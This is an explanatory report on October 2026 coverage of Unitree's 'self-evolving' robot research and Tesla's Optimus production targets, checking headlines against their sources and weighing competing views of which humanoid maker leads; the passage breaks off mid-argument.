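# Unitree versus Tesla Optimus in October 2026 coverage, and what each company had shown

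## The two companies, their robots and the events of October 2026

Unitree Robotics and Tesla both build humanoid robots. Unitree, a Chinese company, has sold humanoids since 2023. Tesla, the American carmaker, began building Optimus on a production line in the autumn of 2026 and does not yet sell it. In late October 2026 TechRadar's *'The beginning of The Matrix'*, a feature by David Nield, compared Unitree's project to let robots improve themselves with Tesla's very large production target. Other outlets made the same comparison, and readers could easily conclude that robots were already improving themselves and that Tesla was already producing them at that scale.

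### Unitree

Wang Xingxing founded Unitree in Hangzhou in August 2016, when he was 26. He had studied mechatronics, which combines mechanical and electronic engineering, and the company's early products were robot dogs. Until 2021, Wang opposed building humanoids because he thought the technology could not cope with such a complicated machine and that humanoids had no practical use. Tang and Huang (2026), researchers at the Beijing magazine Caijing, report that when an investor later asked Wang why he had changed his mind, he said that the orders had come in.

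Unitree released its first humanoid, the full-sized H1, in August 2023. Two years later humanoids were its main business. They brought in under 2% of the company's core revenue in 2023 and almost 52% in 2025, according to *Humanoid Robots in 2026* (2026), a market analysis that draws on Unitree's share prospectus. Three later models matter here, with list prices from Unitree's online store in August 2026:

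- The G1, from $13,500, came out in 2024 as a smaller and cheaper machine than the H1. Its typical buyer is a developer or a research group.
- The R1, from $4,900, is the cheapest of the three. It can respond to speech and to what its cameras see in simple household tasks, though Unitree's customers for humanoids are still mostly institutions.
- The H2, from $29,900, stands 1.8 metres tall and weighs 70 kilograms. Research institutions are the intended buyers of a version with a more powerful Nvidia chip, as Campbell (2026), in *The Robots Cometh*, reported for TIME.

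Hands, extra computing power, batteries, shipping and tax can add to those prices. The prices are still low for two-legged robots, which explains much about who buys them. A university laboratory can afford a G1 without first proving that it will save labour. Entertainment companies and firms that collect training data also buy Unitree's humanoids.

On 19 August 2026 Unitree listed on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. It was the first humanoid robot maker on China's A-share market, where mainland companies trade in yuan, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). The company raised about 6.1 billion yuan, or $904 million, and ended its first day worth 342 billion yuan, close to $50 billion. By 28 August it had lost more than a quarter of that value. Investors were paying mostly for expected growth, since Unitree's revenue in all of 2025 was 1.7 billion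 yuan, roughly $250 million.

### Tesla and Optimus

Tesla is a far bigger company than Unitree, and robots are a small part of its business. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $28.05 billion, more than a hundred times Unitree's revenue for all of 2025. That total included no separate revenue from Optimus.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced Optimus in 2021. The research firm SemiAnalysis dates the robot's first unveiling to 2022. In January 2026 Tesla announced a third generation, with a long-term goal of building 10 million robots a year at factories in Fremont, California, and in Texas. To make room at Fremont, it stopped building two older cars, the Model S and Model X. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), its second-quarter report to investors, reports that workers had removed the car lines and were installing the first lines for Optimus. Tesla planned to keep the first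 robots for itself and use them to collect training data.

Tesla had started producing Optimus by its third-quarter report on 21 October. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports Tesla's statement that these were its first humanoids built to the quality it requires for mass production. Tesla added that both the hardware and the manufacturing process still needed work. It expects to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027, starting with industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or have to run around the clock.

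The two businesses are at different stages. Unitree has customers, most of whom want a robot to experiment on, while Tesla has a factory line and intends to be its own first user. Any comparison depends heavily on what one counts, and two sets of distinctions come up repeatedly.

### Four ways for a robot to pick up a cup

Suppose a video shows a humanoid lifting a cup from a table. The same footage could come from four quite different arrangements.

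In a scripted routine, engineers fix the movement in advance. To pick up a cup, the arm reaches to a set point, the fingers close and the arm rises, while the robot makes small corrections to keep its balance. If someone has moved the cup a hand's width since rehearsal, the fingers miss it. Scripted routines can still be hard to engineer. Unitree's humanoids performed preset martial arts at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala, the television show for Chinese New Year, and Tang and Huang report that the company kept nearly 50 engineers on site for the tuning, which took more than two months.

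Under teleoperation, a person at a distance controls the robot, usually through a headset, gloves or a motion-capture suit. When the operator reaches for a cup, the robot's arm copies the movement. The cup can be anywhere, because a human does the seeing and deciding. Viewers often cannot tell whether a robot is being teleoperated. In October 2026 Unitree released a promotional video of a new model, the H2-X, fighting off an intruder and lifting a car off a trapped victim. The newsletter The Rundown Robotics pointed out that the footage never shows whether an operator was controlling the robot, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised the newsletter's coverage.

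Autonomy means that no human operator takes part during the run. Typically, an AI model trained on many examples of the task turns camera images into movements. A robot trained to pick up a cup can adjust its reach if the cup has moved, but its skill may not extend beyond cups on the table where it was trained. According to Notebookcheck's *Beyond kung fu*, one of Unitree's models lets the G1 do a broader range of tasks by itself, covering 12 categories of manipulation, such as unpacking a tennis racket. This reveals little about how the robot would manage a kind of task it wasn't trained on.

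Generalisation means succeeding with tasks, objects or places that were not in the training data. For example, a robot might walk into a kitchen it has never seen, hear a request for something to drink from, and find and lift an unfamiliar mug. Wang described how far off this is at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026. He said that current models often understand a task and produce roughly the right motion, then fail in the last few centimetres or millimetres before the grasp. A small error in position is enough to cause failure, and the robot does not correct it well once its fingers touch the object.

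Wang has also put a number on the "ChatGPT moment" he is waiting for, the industry's term for the point at which robots handle unfamiliar tasks well enough for wide use. Accounts of his number differ. In Campbell's version, a robot must carry out 80% of spoken commands in an environment that is 80% unfamiliar. *Humanoid Robots in 2026*, which draws on Chinese reports of the August speech, has it completing about 80% of tasks in about 80% of unfamiliar settings. The second version would let a robot fall short in one unfamiliar setting out of five. Under either version, a robot could pass the test and still fail one request in five. Other speakers use the phrase without a number.

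### Counting the cups

Production figures cause similar trouble because an advertisement could use any of several numbers that are all true on the same day. For example, a small pottery has kilns and benches for 1,000 cups a week, which is its design capacity. Its production rate is 60 cups a week, the number the potters finished last week. Its cumulative production is 900 cups, the total made since it opened. Its shipments are 700 cups, the number that have left for the shops. Sales may be lower still if some shops have yet to accept their boxes.

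Tesla designed the Fremont line to build a million Optimus robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. By comparison, Tesla (2026) reported 486,532 car deliveries in the third quarter, about 37,000 a week from all its factories together. On the October call, Musk said that reaching the robot line's design capacity would take at least a year and possibly longer, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, for the electric-vehicle site Electrek. Tesla listed Optimus as being in "Early Ramp", where the ramp is the climb from a new line's first units towards its design capacity. It left the capacity column for the robot blank and disclosed no production figure, as 易 noted. Its second-quarter report had already carried a general warning, under the table of factories, that installed capacity is not the current production rate.

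Unitree shipped 5,511 humanoids in 2025 but recorded 5,215 as sales, because the other 296 had not yet met the conditions for acceptance or for booking the revenue. Both figures cover only two-legged robots. Some rivals use broader counts. AgiBot, another Chinese maker, announced its 15,000th robot in June 2026, a cumulative total that includes machines on wheels. The American company Figure had "delivered" more than 350 robots by April, some of them to its own staff for data collection and development.

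None of these counts measures how much work the robots do. A robot can leave the factory, reach a customer and count as a sale, then spend most of its time switched off in a laboratory. Manufacturers rarely publish how often a person has to step in or how many productive hours a robot manages in a shift, both of which *Humanoid Robots in 2026* lists among the things a factory manager would want to know.

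### The month in order

- 12 to 16 October: Shanghai hosted the China International Industry Fair. Wang told the opening ceremony that the "ChatGPT moment" for robots could come within a year or two.
- 21 October: Tesla published its third-quarter report and held its call with investors. It announced the start of Optimus production, and Musk discussed the target of about 20,000 robots a week. He also said that many humanoid demonstrations are only scripted routines, and promised a video within a month or two of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance.
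- The week of 19 October: the South China Morning Post reported that Unitree was developing an AI system to let its humanoids improve without human engineers.
- 24 October: TechRadar published its feature, which covered Figure as well as Unitree and Tesla.

Wang's forecast for the "ChatGPT moment" shortened quickly. In July he told Campbell it was two to ten years away. In August he said two or three years if things went well, and five to ten if they did not. By October he said one or two. China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026) reports that his reason was the arrival of OpenAI's GPT-6. Wang said Unitree was trying the model on all kinds of robots with very good results, and that his biggest mistake of the past decade or so had been "not believing in AI enough". His later forecast therefore rests mainly on progress in general AI models,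 most of it made outside Unitree. He also said that Unitree and other companies were running pilots in factories, but that both generalisation and efficiency had to improve before robots could work there in large numbers.

The self-improvement project was not entirely new in October either. Wang had first spoken publicly about "self-evolving" AI in August, at the celebration of Unitree's listing, where he described it as a direction for advance research.

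Much of the month's news was about things still in the future, including the weekly target, the self-improving robots and the "ChatGPT moment", and the coverage often mixed these with what already existed. Tesla had built some robots to its production standard, and Unitree had pilots under way in factories. This report separates what each company had shown by early December 2026 from what it had only announced.

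## What the headlines said and what their sources said

In a TechRadar feature on 24 October, David Nield promised "big updates" from Unitree, Tesla and Figure, but the headline on the article's own page named only Unitree and Tesla. It begins with "Unitree says" and presents the company's "self-evolving robots" as the next big leap for humanoids. It ends with Tesla's production of Optimus, which "ramps up to hit 20,000 robots a week". Nield adds in his opening that Unitree's robots will improve "without any input from human engineers", and he presents the project as that week's news.

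Musk and Wang had each said something more limited than what the headlines reported. Nield's article does include, further down, at least one thing its headline leaves out.

### Twenty thousand robots a week

On the 21 October call, three days before the feature came out, Musk said that rate was at least a year away, which means late October 2027 at the earliest. According to 易, Musk expected production to increase very slowly because Optimus has about 10,000 parts and output is limited by whichever part has the weakest supply. He also told investors not to expect large sales in 2027.

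TechRadar's phrase "ramps up to hit" could mean that production is climbing and that Tesla's goal is 20,000 a week. Read that way, the headline is true, since Tesla calls the present stage "Early Ramp", but it omits that the goal is a year or more away. Because the verb is in the present tense and no date is given, the headline reads more naturally as a false claim that Tesla is about to reach that rate.

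Another of Musk's remarks on the call shows how wrong the figure of 20,000 robots a week is. He wants Tesla to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots for its planned Optimus Academy, where they would practise tasks to produce training data. A line running at that rate would supply the whole Academy in a week or less, but Musk described those robots as something Tesla still had to build.

The figure is genuine, but it is the design capacity of the Fremont line. TechRadar left out Musk's date and reported the figure in the present tense, which made it look like current production.

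### Other headlines about the same robots

A headline could have included the missing date. On 22 October, Lambert led his Electrek article with the delay of deliveries to late 2027 and the continuing trouble with the hands. 易's headline for Huxiu, published the same day, means roughly "Optimus starts production, but Musk cools things down for humanoid robots". Both writers put the limitation next to the news, two days before TechRadar published. "Cools" is 易's own reading and perhaps a little strong, since Musk gave later dates but Tesla kept its long-term goal of 10 million robots a year.

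EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (27 October 2026) could leave readers with the opposite impression to TechRadar's, that Tesla had no number in mind. The headline is accurate about Tesla's written third-quarter update, which EconoTimes was working from, but it omits the weekly target Musk gave on the call. Even this careful article begins with Tesla building robots on "high-volume lines", a phrase that describes the lines' purpose, since Tesla had not disclosed the volume.

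The day before, the same site had run a headline with Musk's forecast of 100 million humanoids by 2031 and makers' sales of 36,000 in the first half of 2026. The 36,000 is a count by the research firm Frost & Sullivan that includes small, wheeled and pre-programmed machines. Only 6,000 were full-size humanoids of the kind most readers would picture. The site explained what the count included directly under the headline, where few people could miss it.

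The 20,000 figure had been circulating for at least a month by then. On 29 September, the finance site 24/7 Wall St. published *Elon Musk Wants To Build 20,000 Optimus Robots A Week* (Tiarsmith, 2026). The word "Wants" in the headline fits the evidence. The article calls the figure an aspiration and points out that Tesla had reported no production anywhere near it. A summary box above the text is less careful, because it compares the weekly target with current output of "several hundred" without specifying whether that is per week or in total.

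The rest of Tiarsmith's headline, that Tesla "Still Can't Get The Hands To Work", goes further than the reporting behind it. The main evidence is that workers still put together the more than 100 screws and small components in each hand. That would make a hand slow and expensive to build, but it may still work well. The Information, a subscription news site, got this detail from unnamed people familiar with the matter. Electrek and Futurism repeated it, and 24/7 Wall St. took it from them. Tiarsmith explains all this in the article and notes that Tesla had not confirmed the detail.

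Tesla confirmed part of the story three weeks later. On the October call, Musk and other executives described the hand as the hardest piece of hardware left, and 易 lists custom gears, structural design and long-term reliability among the difficulties. The worry about the hands was well founded, but the September headline overstated what anyone knew at the time.

In July, the day after Tesla's second-quarter call, the news site PYMNTS published *Tesla Says Optimus Is the First Robot That Learns by Watching* (2026), which already described the robot as "now in production" at Fremont. But in its own report for that quarter, Tesla still expected production to begin later in the year.

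The PYMNTS headline also altered Musk's claim. On the July call he said that no humanoid could yet do generalised tasks and that Optimus "will be the first one that is capable of doing that". The headline changed "will be" to "is" and replaced doing generalised tasks with learning by watching. These are different abilities, because a robot could learn one job from videos of people doing it and still be unable to do another. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI, had said only that Optimus "can learn quite a bit" by observing factory workers.

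### The engineers who stay involved

Nield took the Unitree story from the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, which was reporting a speech Wang gave in Hangzhou on 22 October at Unitree's first conference for its business partners. LampLighter (2026) copied the later paragraphs of Nield's article that quote Wang into *Unitree Says 'self-evolving Robots' Are Next for Humanoids*, a post on the discussion site Drudge Retort. Wang said that robotics engineers used to write and debug everything by hand and that this was relatively inefficient. As AI models improved, he expected them to take on "more of the planning and iteration" and reduce the need for human intervention.

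Needing engineers less is very different from not needing them. According to the same paragraphs, people give feedback and assess performance, and the eventual goal is to automate as much as possible. Nield therefore corrects the article's opening later in the text.

Российская газета's *Китайские инженеры привьют роботам саморазвитие* (2026), a report in the Russian government's newspaper, also relays the South China Morning Post, but gives the quotation in a slightly stronger form. In its version, AI would take on a large part of the planning and debugging, where TechRadar's English has "more of", though both versions leave some work to people. Wang was speaking to a Chinese audience, so some of the difference may come from translation.

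Chinese coverage of the speech offers the best defence of Nield's phrase. *宇树科技正预研物理AI自进化大模型* (徐 and 刘, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes Wang on the cycle he has in mind: the model finds research papers, writes code, trains in simulation, moves on to real tests and then scores the results itself. The description mentions no people, so a reporter who had only that sentence could reasonably conclude that engineers were no longer involved.

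Wang had been more specific in August. In his speech at the World Robot Conference, he described Unitree's staff setting the rules, constraints and tools at the beginning and sharing the scoring with AI at the end, according to *王兴兴上市后首次公开演讲*, an edited text published by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网. He said people were kept in the process because they can easily tell a good result from a bad one. The scoring matters because it determines which changes the system treats as improvements. Unitree may have decided to remove the human scorers between August and October, but Wang was more likely just being brief, since Nield's account of the October speech still includes people who assess performance.

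In Wang's scheme, a general AI model does most of the improving, by writing control software and having it tried out on robots. The robots serve mainly to test that software, although Wang also wants robots in use to send back data. The term "self-evolving" is confusing because it suggests a robot that gets better by itself, perhaps by learning from each day's work. 于 (2026), in *Unitree bets on 'self-evolving' AI to accelerate robot revolution*, an August report for China Daily, more accurately describes a system to automate much of the robot development cycle. Wang encouraged the confusion himself, since he also spoke that day of "even enabling robots to evolve themselves".

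### A plan from August

Wang introduced the system at Unitree's listing celebration, a lunch that 雷峰网 dates to 19 August, and explained it at greater length in Beijing the next day. 于's report came out that afternoon, so English-language readers could have known about the plan since August. Wang spoke about the system again in the week that Nield's article appeared. 于 also wrote that the system could shorten development "if successful".

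Some of what Wang said in October was new. He gave the system a version number, V1.0, and called it Unitree's most important initiative of the year, according to Российская газета. He also described experiments with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to *宇树王兴兴：物理AI会在未来两三年突破，非常害怕浪费每一天* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), a robot had painted a picture and placed stones on a Go board with no training for either task. Those experiments tested whether a general model could control a robot directly. The results did not come from the self-evolving system, but readers could easily confuse the two because Wang discussed both in one speech.

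新浪网 observed that Unitree had disclosed mainly the technical idea behind the system. The company had yet to show how efficiently the system trains robots, how well skills carry over to new settings or how often the robots succeed in the real world. The August date matters because someone who thinks the plan is a few days old has no reason to ask what it has produced.

Xinhua's word for Unitree's work on V1.0 is 预研 (yùyán), meaning research that comes before development proper. Wang had used the same word in August. Other outlets moved the project further along:

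- 新浪网 and another portal, Phoenix, both wrote that Unitree was developing the system.
- Nield wrote that it "will enable" the robots to improve.
- Российская газета's headline means roughly "Chinese engineers will instil self-development in robots".
- In TechRadar's headline, Unitree's self-evolving robots already "are" the next big leap, although the headline does attribute the claim to Unitree.

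A reader who saw only the last outlet's wording would expect a product soon, but Unitree had described research into whether and how to build one. Each outlet's choice of verb is defensible by itself, and the outlets were not copying one another in that order.

The project's catchy name may have come about in a similar way. On the day of the speech, 凤凰网's *宇树科技王兴兴：真的非常害怕浪费每一天* (2026), the Phoenix report, called the project 宇树预演, "Unitree Rehearsal", as does Nield. But 预演 (yùyǎn, rehearsal) differs from 预研 (yùyán, advance research) only in the tone of its second syllable. Someone who heard Wang say that Unitree was doing advance research could have written down "Unitree Rehearsal" as a name. This is a guess, and Unitree may well have chosen the name, which would suit a system that tries things in simulation first. Xinhua's report gives only the longer title, "Physical AI Robot Self-Evolution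 V1.0".

Wang's forecast about housework also varied between reports. 凤凰网 reported that robots might be able to tidy a room on command by the end of 2026 or in 2027 if progress was fast. 新浪网 gave much the same timetable, but as a hope for Unitree's robots in ordinary homes. Российская газета gave 2027 or 2028 and said the robots "will be able" to do it. Nield, writing about all three companies, joked that the robots would tackle the major jobs first, "tidying up after us". Wang expected robots to catch on in commercial services sooner than in homes or factories, which makes that order doubtful, at least for Unitree.

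### Two titles for one article

Nield's feature also circulated under different wording, which included "The beginning of The Matrix" and the opinion that Tesla "should be worried". The headline with 20,000 robots a week makes Tesla look like a company about to flood the market, while the warning makes it look like one that is falling behind.

The "Unitree says" title was probably there from the start, because the article's web address contains its wording, including the 20,000 robots a week, and publishers usually form the address from a headline when they create the page. The other title may have run alongside it. The page code for Richards (2026), *Gundam suits, backflips, and a robot Harry Kane*, a July TechRadar article about AgiBot, also contains two titles, the second more sober and built around a quotation. Another October TechRadar article, *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough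 could happen in 2027*, also appears in search results under a different title. Huxiu's page for 易's article has a second title too, which gives Musk's date for outside deliveries in place of the line about cooling things down.

Headlines can change again when readers share them. On 26 October, LampLighter posted Nield's article on Drudge Retort under a shortened headline that left out Tesla. The user had read well past the headline and copied out the passage about people staying involved. A few comments later, the same user asked whether the robots would be able to "evolve and build new versions of themselves", whereas Wang had talked about AI writing software for robots. A single commenter proves little about readers in general.

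## Three views of who was ahead

The two titles on Nield's feature put different companies ahead, and people who follow humanoids were just as divided. Analysts at SemiAnalysis expected Unitree to dominate robotics. Musk said that nobody was close to Tesla. Lambert, who edits Electrek, replied that XPeng and Boston Dynamics looked at least as far along. They agreed on many of the facts but disagreed about which problem a company has to solve first, and therefore about whether selling a cheap, limited robot gives it a head start.

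### The case for Unitree

In June 2026, Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki argued in *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* that Unitree was repeating the rise of two older Chinese companies, the carmaker BYD and the drone maker DJI.

BYD started with batteries, which made up 30 to 40% of the cost of an electric car's parts. Because it made its own, it could cut car prices further than rivals that had to buy them. Buyers in China took only 8,159 electric cars in 2011, the year BYD launched its first fully electric model. In 2020 BYD found a way to fit more of a cheap, safe type of battery into a car, which gave ordinary drivers enough range for long trips. It shipped 189,000 electric vehicles that year and 600,000 the next, and by 2025 it had overtaken Tesla in battery-only cars.

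DJI, where Wang once worked, began with a worse product. Its first Phantom drone cost $679 in 2013, had no camera and flew for ten minutes. Hobbyists bought it anyway, because building a drone themselves cost about twice as much. Later models had steady cameras, which attracted estate agents, wedding photographers and surveyors.

If Unitree is on the same path as BYD, the limits of its present robots matter less than who is paying for the next ones. Its equivalent of BYD's battery is the actuator, the motor and gearbox that move each joint. Actuators make up 50 to 70% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. Many makers pair a small motor with a gearbox that multiplies its turning force 30 to 200 times. These gearboxes are precise but expensive and hard to make. Unitree uses a stronger motor and a simple gearbox that multiplies the force less than 20 times. This design can be up to 80% cheaper,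 and many factories can produce it.

The drawback is that with less help from the gearbox, the motor needs more current, and doubling the current quadruples the heat it gives off. Early G1 robots could hold two or three kilograms with bent arms for two or three minutes, then needed at least half an hour to cool. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that by June 2026, a G1 could carry five kilograms for 10 to 15 minutes. Unitree seems to have achieved this through many small changes, such as smoother-running motors, denser copper windings and extra cooling around the pelvis. The analysts had no endurance-test results for the new actuators, so it is less clear how long they last.

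Unitree can also turn a redesigned actuator into a sample within weeks, while a Western company may need three months or more because the work passes through many suppliers. Unitree's suppliers are a few hours away by train, and parts in China can cost 20 to 40% less than Western ones. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) lists motors, gear reducers, controllers and laser sensors among the components that Unitree develops itself.

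The customers who fund Unitree's work are mostly researchers. Nvidia, Apple and Meta have each bought hundreds of G1s, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. *Humanoid Robots in 2026* compares the G1's role to that of CUDA, the software platform that drew developers to Nvidia's chips before every chip had a profitable use in AI. A student who learns robotics on a G1 is likely to want another in their first job.

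The research market also seems profitable. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that a G1's parts cost $8,976 and that Unitree keeps 67% of a pre-tax price of about $27,300. That price is roughly twice the starting price in Unitree's online store. If the cheapest G1's parts cost the same, its margin would be closer to a third.

Wang's comments extend this argument, which is mainly about hardware, to AI. He expects general AI models such as GPT-6 to take over more of the work of writing robot software. If he is right, Unitree benefits whenever any laboratory releases a better general model, without having to build the best one itself. Other robot makers could use the same model, but if everyone has similar AI, the company with the cheapest capable robot body is in a strong position.

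The comparison with BYD and DJI has a weakness. People drive BYD's cars and pilot DJI's drones, so cheaper hardware was useful as soon as it worked well. A humanoid saves much less labour if a person has to control it.

Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that Unitree shipped up to 250 humanoids for industrial use in 2025, under 5% of its total for the year. These robots mostly carry light boxes, and most still depend on teleoperation. The analysts calculate that a G1 moving plastic bins would cost less than a human worker at $30 an hour, even if a person controls the robot all the time, it lasts only two years and it spends a third to a half of its time cooling down. They describe these as early-stage numbers. The result must depend heavily on the operator's wage, because a person is still doing the job remotely.

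American policy could also slow Unitree down. *Humanoid Robots in 2026* notes that on 28 July the US communications regulator stopped authorising new foreign-made advanced robots unless the Department of War approves them. Robots already authorised are unaffected. But Unitree relies on fast redesigns, and American laboratories are among its best customers, so it needs to be able to sell new versions in the US.

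### The case for Tesla

Musk explained his view most fully on Tesla's second-quarter call in July (Tesla, 2026). He told investors that the impressive robot demonstrations they had seen online were "pre-programmed or remote controlled". In his view, a useful humanoid does a job after someone asks for it or shows it a video, without any programming, and no company had built one. By that standard, Unitree has sold thousands of robots that lack the most important ability, and its sales lead is weak evidence of which company will build a useful humanoid first.

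Musk considers hands nearly as important. He wants Optimus to match human dexterity and then exceed it. Lambert reported that Musk said on the October call that this is so hard because the fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects but still survive constant wear, and a robot's skin cannot heal. Musk also wanted to be sure a robot would not wear out after a month of use. A G1 carrying bins can avoid much of this difficulty because the task requires so little of its hands.

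The maker of a new electric car can buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from existing suppliers, but Musk said Optimus had no supply chain at all, so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself. For that reason he called Optimus the hardest product to scale that Tesla had ever made. The same difficulty could protect Tesla later. A rival that solved the AI and the hands would still have to work out how to make thousands of unfamiliar parts in car-industry quantities, and Tesla would have been doing that for years.

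Tesla also believes it has a head start in AI. Elluswamy, its vice president of AI, said on the July call that the team behind Tesla's self-driving software was using the same approach for Optimus, in which a single trained system turns camera images into control signals. Self-driving cars and humanoids both have to react to a changing scene in real time, so some of the experience should carry over. But a robot doing useful work has to touch things constantly, which a self-driving car is mostly designed to avoid.

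Tesla's case has less outside support than Unitree's. Sacra's *Tesla Scale Threat to Humanoids*, a short note from a research firm, calls Tesla the only contender able to combine robot design, AI training and factory scale in one company. According to the note, the robots would get their first large-scale training in Tesla's own plants, and sales to other companies would follow. This reasoning does not depend on Musk's opinion of his rivals, but the note also relies on a target of 50,000 to 100,000 robots in 2026, which was unrealistic for a line that started production in the autumn.

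Gill Pratt, a roboticist with no stake in Tesla, runs the Toyota Research Institute, which works with Boston Dynamics. The institute's *Behind the Threat to Tesla’s Optimus Robot From Toyota and Boston Dynamics* relays his view that new AI could let humanoids handle many tasks that nobody has explicitly taught them. He said the next challenge is getting a robot to combine skills from different tasks in a new situation. Pratt agrees with Musk about where the difficulty lies, but he was not predicting that Tesla would solve it first.

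In an old post about Optimus learning to walk outdoors, Electrek predicted that Tesla would have useful humanoids at scale before unsupervised self-driving. That order now looks wrong, because by July 2026 Tesla reported more than 380,000 miles of unsupervised robotaxi driving, while Musk was still telling investors that no humanoid could do general work.

Musk's description of rival demonstrations as scripted or teleoperated was too sweeping. The television programme *60 Minutes* showed Boston Dynamics' robot Atlas sorting roof racks by itself, using a skill it had acquired through machine learning (JLW Newsletter, 2026). But this was one trained task, so it does not contradict Musk's narrower claim that no humanoid can do generalised work. After an Optimus fell over at an event in Miami, Fortune (2025) reported that people had asked the same questions about Tesla.

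Tesla says it has shown so little because competitors study its videos frame by frame and copy what they can. It made this complaint when it again delayed unveiling its third-generation robot, Electrek reported. The worry is reasonable, because a rival can redesign a joint in weeks. But outsiders can't tell from Tesla's secrecy whether it was far ahead or badly stuck.

The manufacturing argument also has a gap, because a company that makes its own parts still needs materials. In April 2025 Musk said that Chinese export controls on rare-earth magnets had disrupted Optimus production (Fortune, 2025). Knuhtsen and colleagues add that Tesla buys parts for Optimus in China and will probably keep doing so. In September, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) relayed a report that suppliers could not keep up and that the robots' hands broke.

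None of this disproves Musk's claim, which is mostly about the future. Hale (2026) reports in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* that in early December Musk still expected a useful Optimus at scale in the fourth quarter of 2027.

### The case against a two-company race

Musk sees more than one serious competitor. The same Fortune article reported his worry that Chinese companies would fill the rest of the world's top ten robot makers, behind Tesla. TIME printed, with Campbell's article, his remark that Tesla saw no "significant competitors outside of China". Only the Chinese company among Lambert's two candidates fits that description, since the other is American.

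Tesla listed hands, durability and AI as unsolved problems. Lambert argued that every humanoid maker is struggling with them, so working on them does not put Tesla ahead. By his reasoning, the comparison depends on what the other companies have managed to do.

In September, the Chinese carmaker XPeng started up a production line in Guangzhou for its humanoid robot, IRON, and XPENG (2026) announced that a finished robot had walked off the line by itself. The company claims that IRON can carry out complex tasks without remote control, using an AI model that runs on the robot's own chips. Its first planned jobs are guiding tours, helping shoppers and accompanying patrols, all on XPeng's premises. Mass production was due by the end of 2026 and deliveries in 2027.

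Lambert had already gone further in Electrek's *XPeng starts IRON humanoid robot production as Tesla Optimus stalls* (2026), where he wrote that he believed XPeng "is leading the space". He also noted that XPeng had not shipped a robot to a paying customer. Humanoid.guide's *XPeng commissions production line for IRON humanoid robot* sensibly argues that a working line is better evidence than another prototype that a company means to manufacture, but that one finished robot does not demonstrate volume production.

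XPeng matters here mainly because it closely resembles Tesla. It mass-produces cars, designs its own AI chips, and hopes eventually to build a million robots a year, which is also the design capacity of Tesla's Fremont line. CleanTechnica's *Is Musk Conceding Ground?* (2025) adds that XPeng can draw on a carmaker's supply chain and has opened a facility in Guangzhou to produce training data. Sacra's claim that only Tesla combines these strengths is therefore hard to accept.

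Boston Dynamics is the older rival, owned by the carmaker Hyundai. In January 2026 Electrek reported that its Atlas robot was already working autonomously in Hyundai's factories. Metavert's *Boston Dynamics vs Tesla Bot* reported that robots were going to Hyundai's plant in Georgia and to Google DeepMind, and that every Atlas planned for 2026 was already promised to a customer. In August, *Humanoid Robots in 2026* still listed Atlas as in pilots and early production, with no published count. Some of these robots are staying within Hyundai's group, much as Tesla's first robots are staying at Tesla.

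Figure has a customer outside its own group. Campbell reported that Figure's earlier model helped assemble 30,000 cars at BMW's plant in South Carolina in 2025, and that Figure sent a newer one there in late June 2026. New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) puts the work at more than 1,250 hours, which one person on a 40-hour week would complete in about seven months. That is a small amount of labour, but it was done on another company's production line. By contrast, Musk said that as of January 2026 the Optimus robots in Tesla's factories were mainly there to learn and collect data.

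AgiBot is the closest to Unitree in number of robots shipped. The research firm Omdia at first estimated that AgiBot shipped more in 2025, with 5,168 robots to Unitree's 4,200 or so. Unitree objected, and later reports of Omdia's figures put both companies above 5,000. AgiBot has demonstrated robots in factories, but *Humanoid Robots in 2026* found no disclosed figure for how many were doing paid, productive work.

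Agility, an American company that rarely appears in these comparisons, perhaps has the best claim on that measure. The logistics company GXO pays for Agility's robot Digit to move bins, which it does with simple grippers instead of hands. JLW Newsletter named Agility the current winner because its robot "actually" works, and Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in July. Digit succeeds partly because its job is narrow, and it would not meet Musk's definition of a useful humanoid.

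Lambert's comparison, which includes more companies, casts more doubt on Tesla's lead than on Unitree's. Neither Tesla nor XPeng had an outside customer for its humanoid in October, and both were just starting production, while Unitree had sold thousands. The comparison weakens the case for Unitree only if one gives little weight to robots in laboratories.

### Where the three views part

The argument comes down to three disputed points. On each, someone who holds one of these views should expect something different to happen next.

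The three views differ first on whether building more robots is an advantage before the robots are useful. Knuhtsen and colleagues think it is, because sales pay for redesigns and give Unitree bargaining power with suppliers. If they are right, Unitree's prices should keep falling, and more of its robots should go to warehouses that reorder. Musk thinks most of that lead will disappear once somebody builds a humanoid that can do general work, and that Tesla's own early robots matter mainly for the data they collect and what Tesla learns about manufacturing. Lambert's position suggests that the companies that build the most robots may not be the ones with the most useful robots. This was already the case in 2026, when Unitree and AgiBot led in volume while Figure and Agility had paying industrial customers.

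The second is whether either company's learning plan works. Wang is counting on general AI models, including those that other companies build, to find better ways of controlling robots. If that works, a G1 should improve noticeably after a major new model comes out, even with the same hardware. Tesla is counting on data from its factory workers and from thousands of robots practising in the Optimus Academy. If that works, Optimus should improve most once that fleet exists, and makers without a comparable fleet should fall behind. If neither plan gives its company an advantage, several companies should reach similar abilities at about the same time. This is a real possibility, because XPeng has its own data facility and Boston Dynamics works with Google DeepMind.

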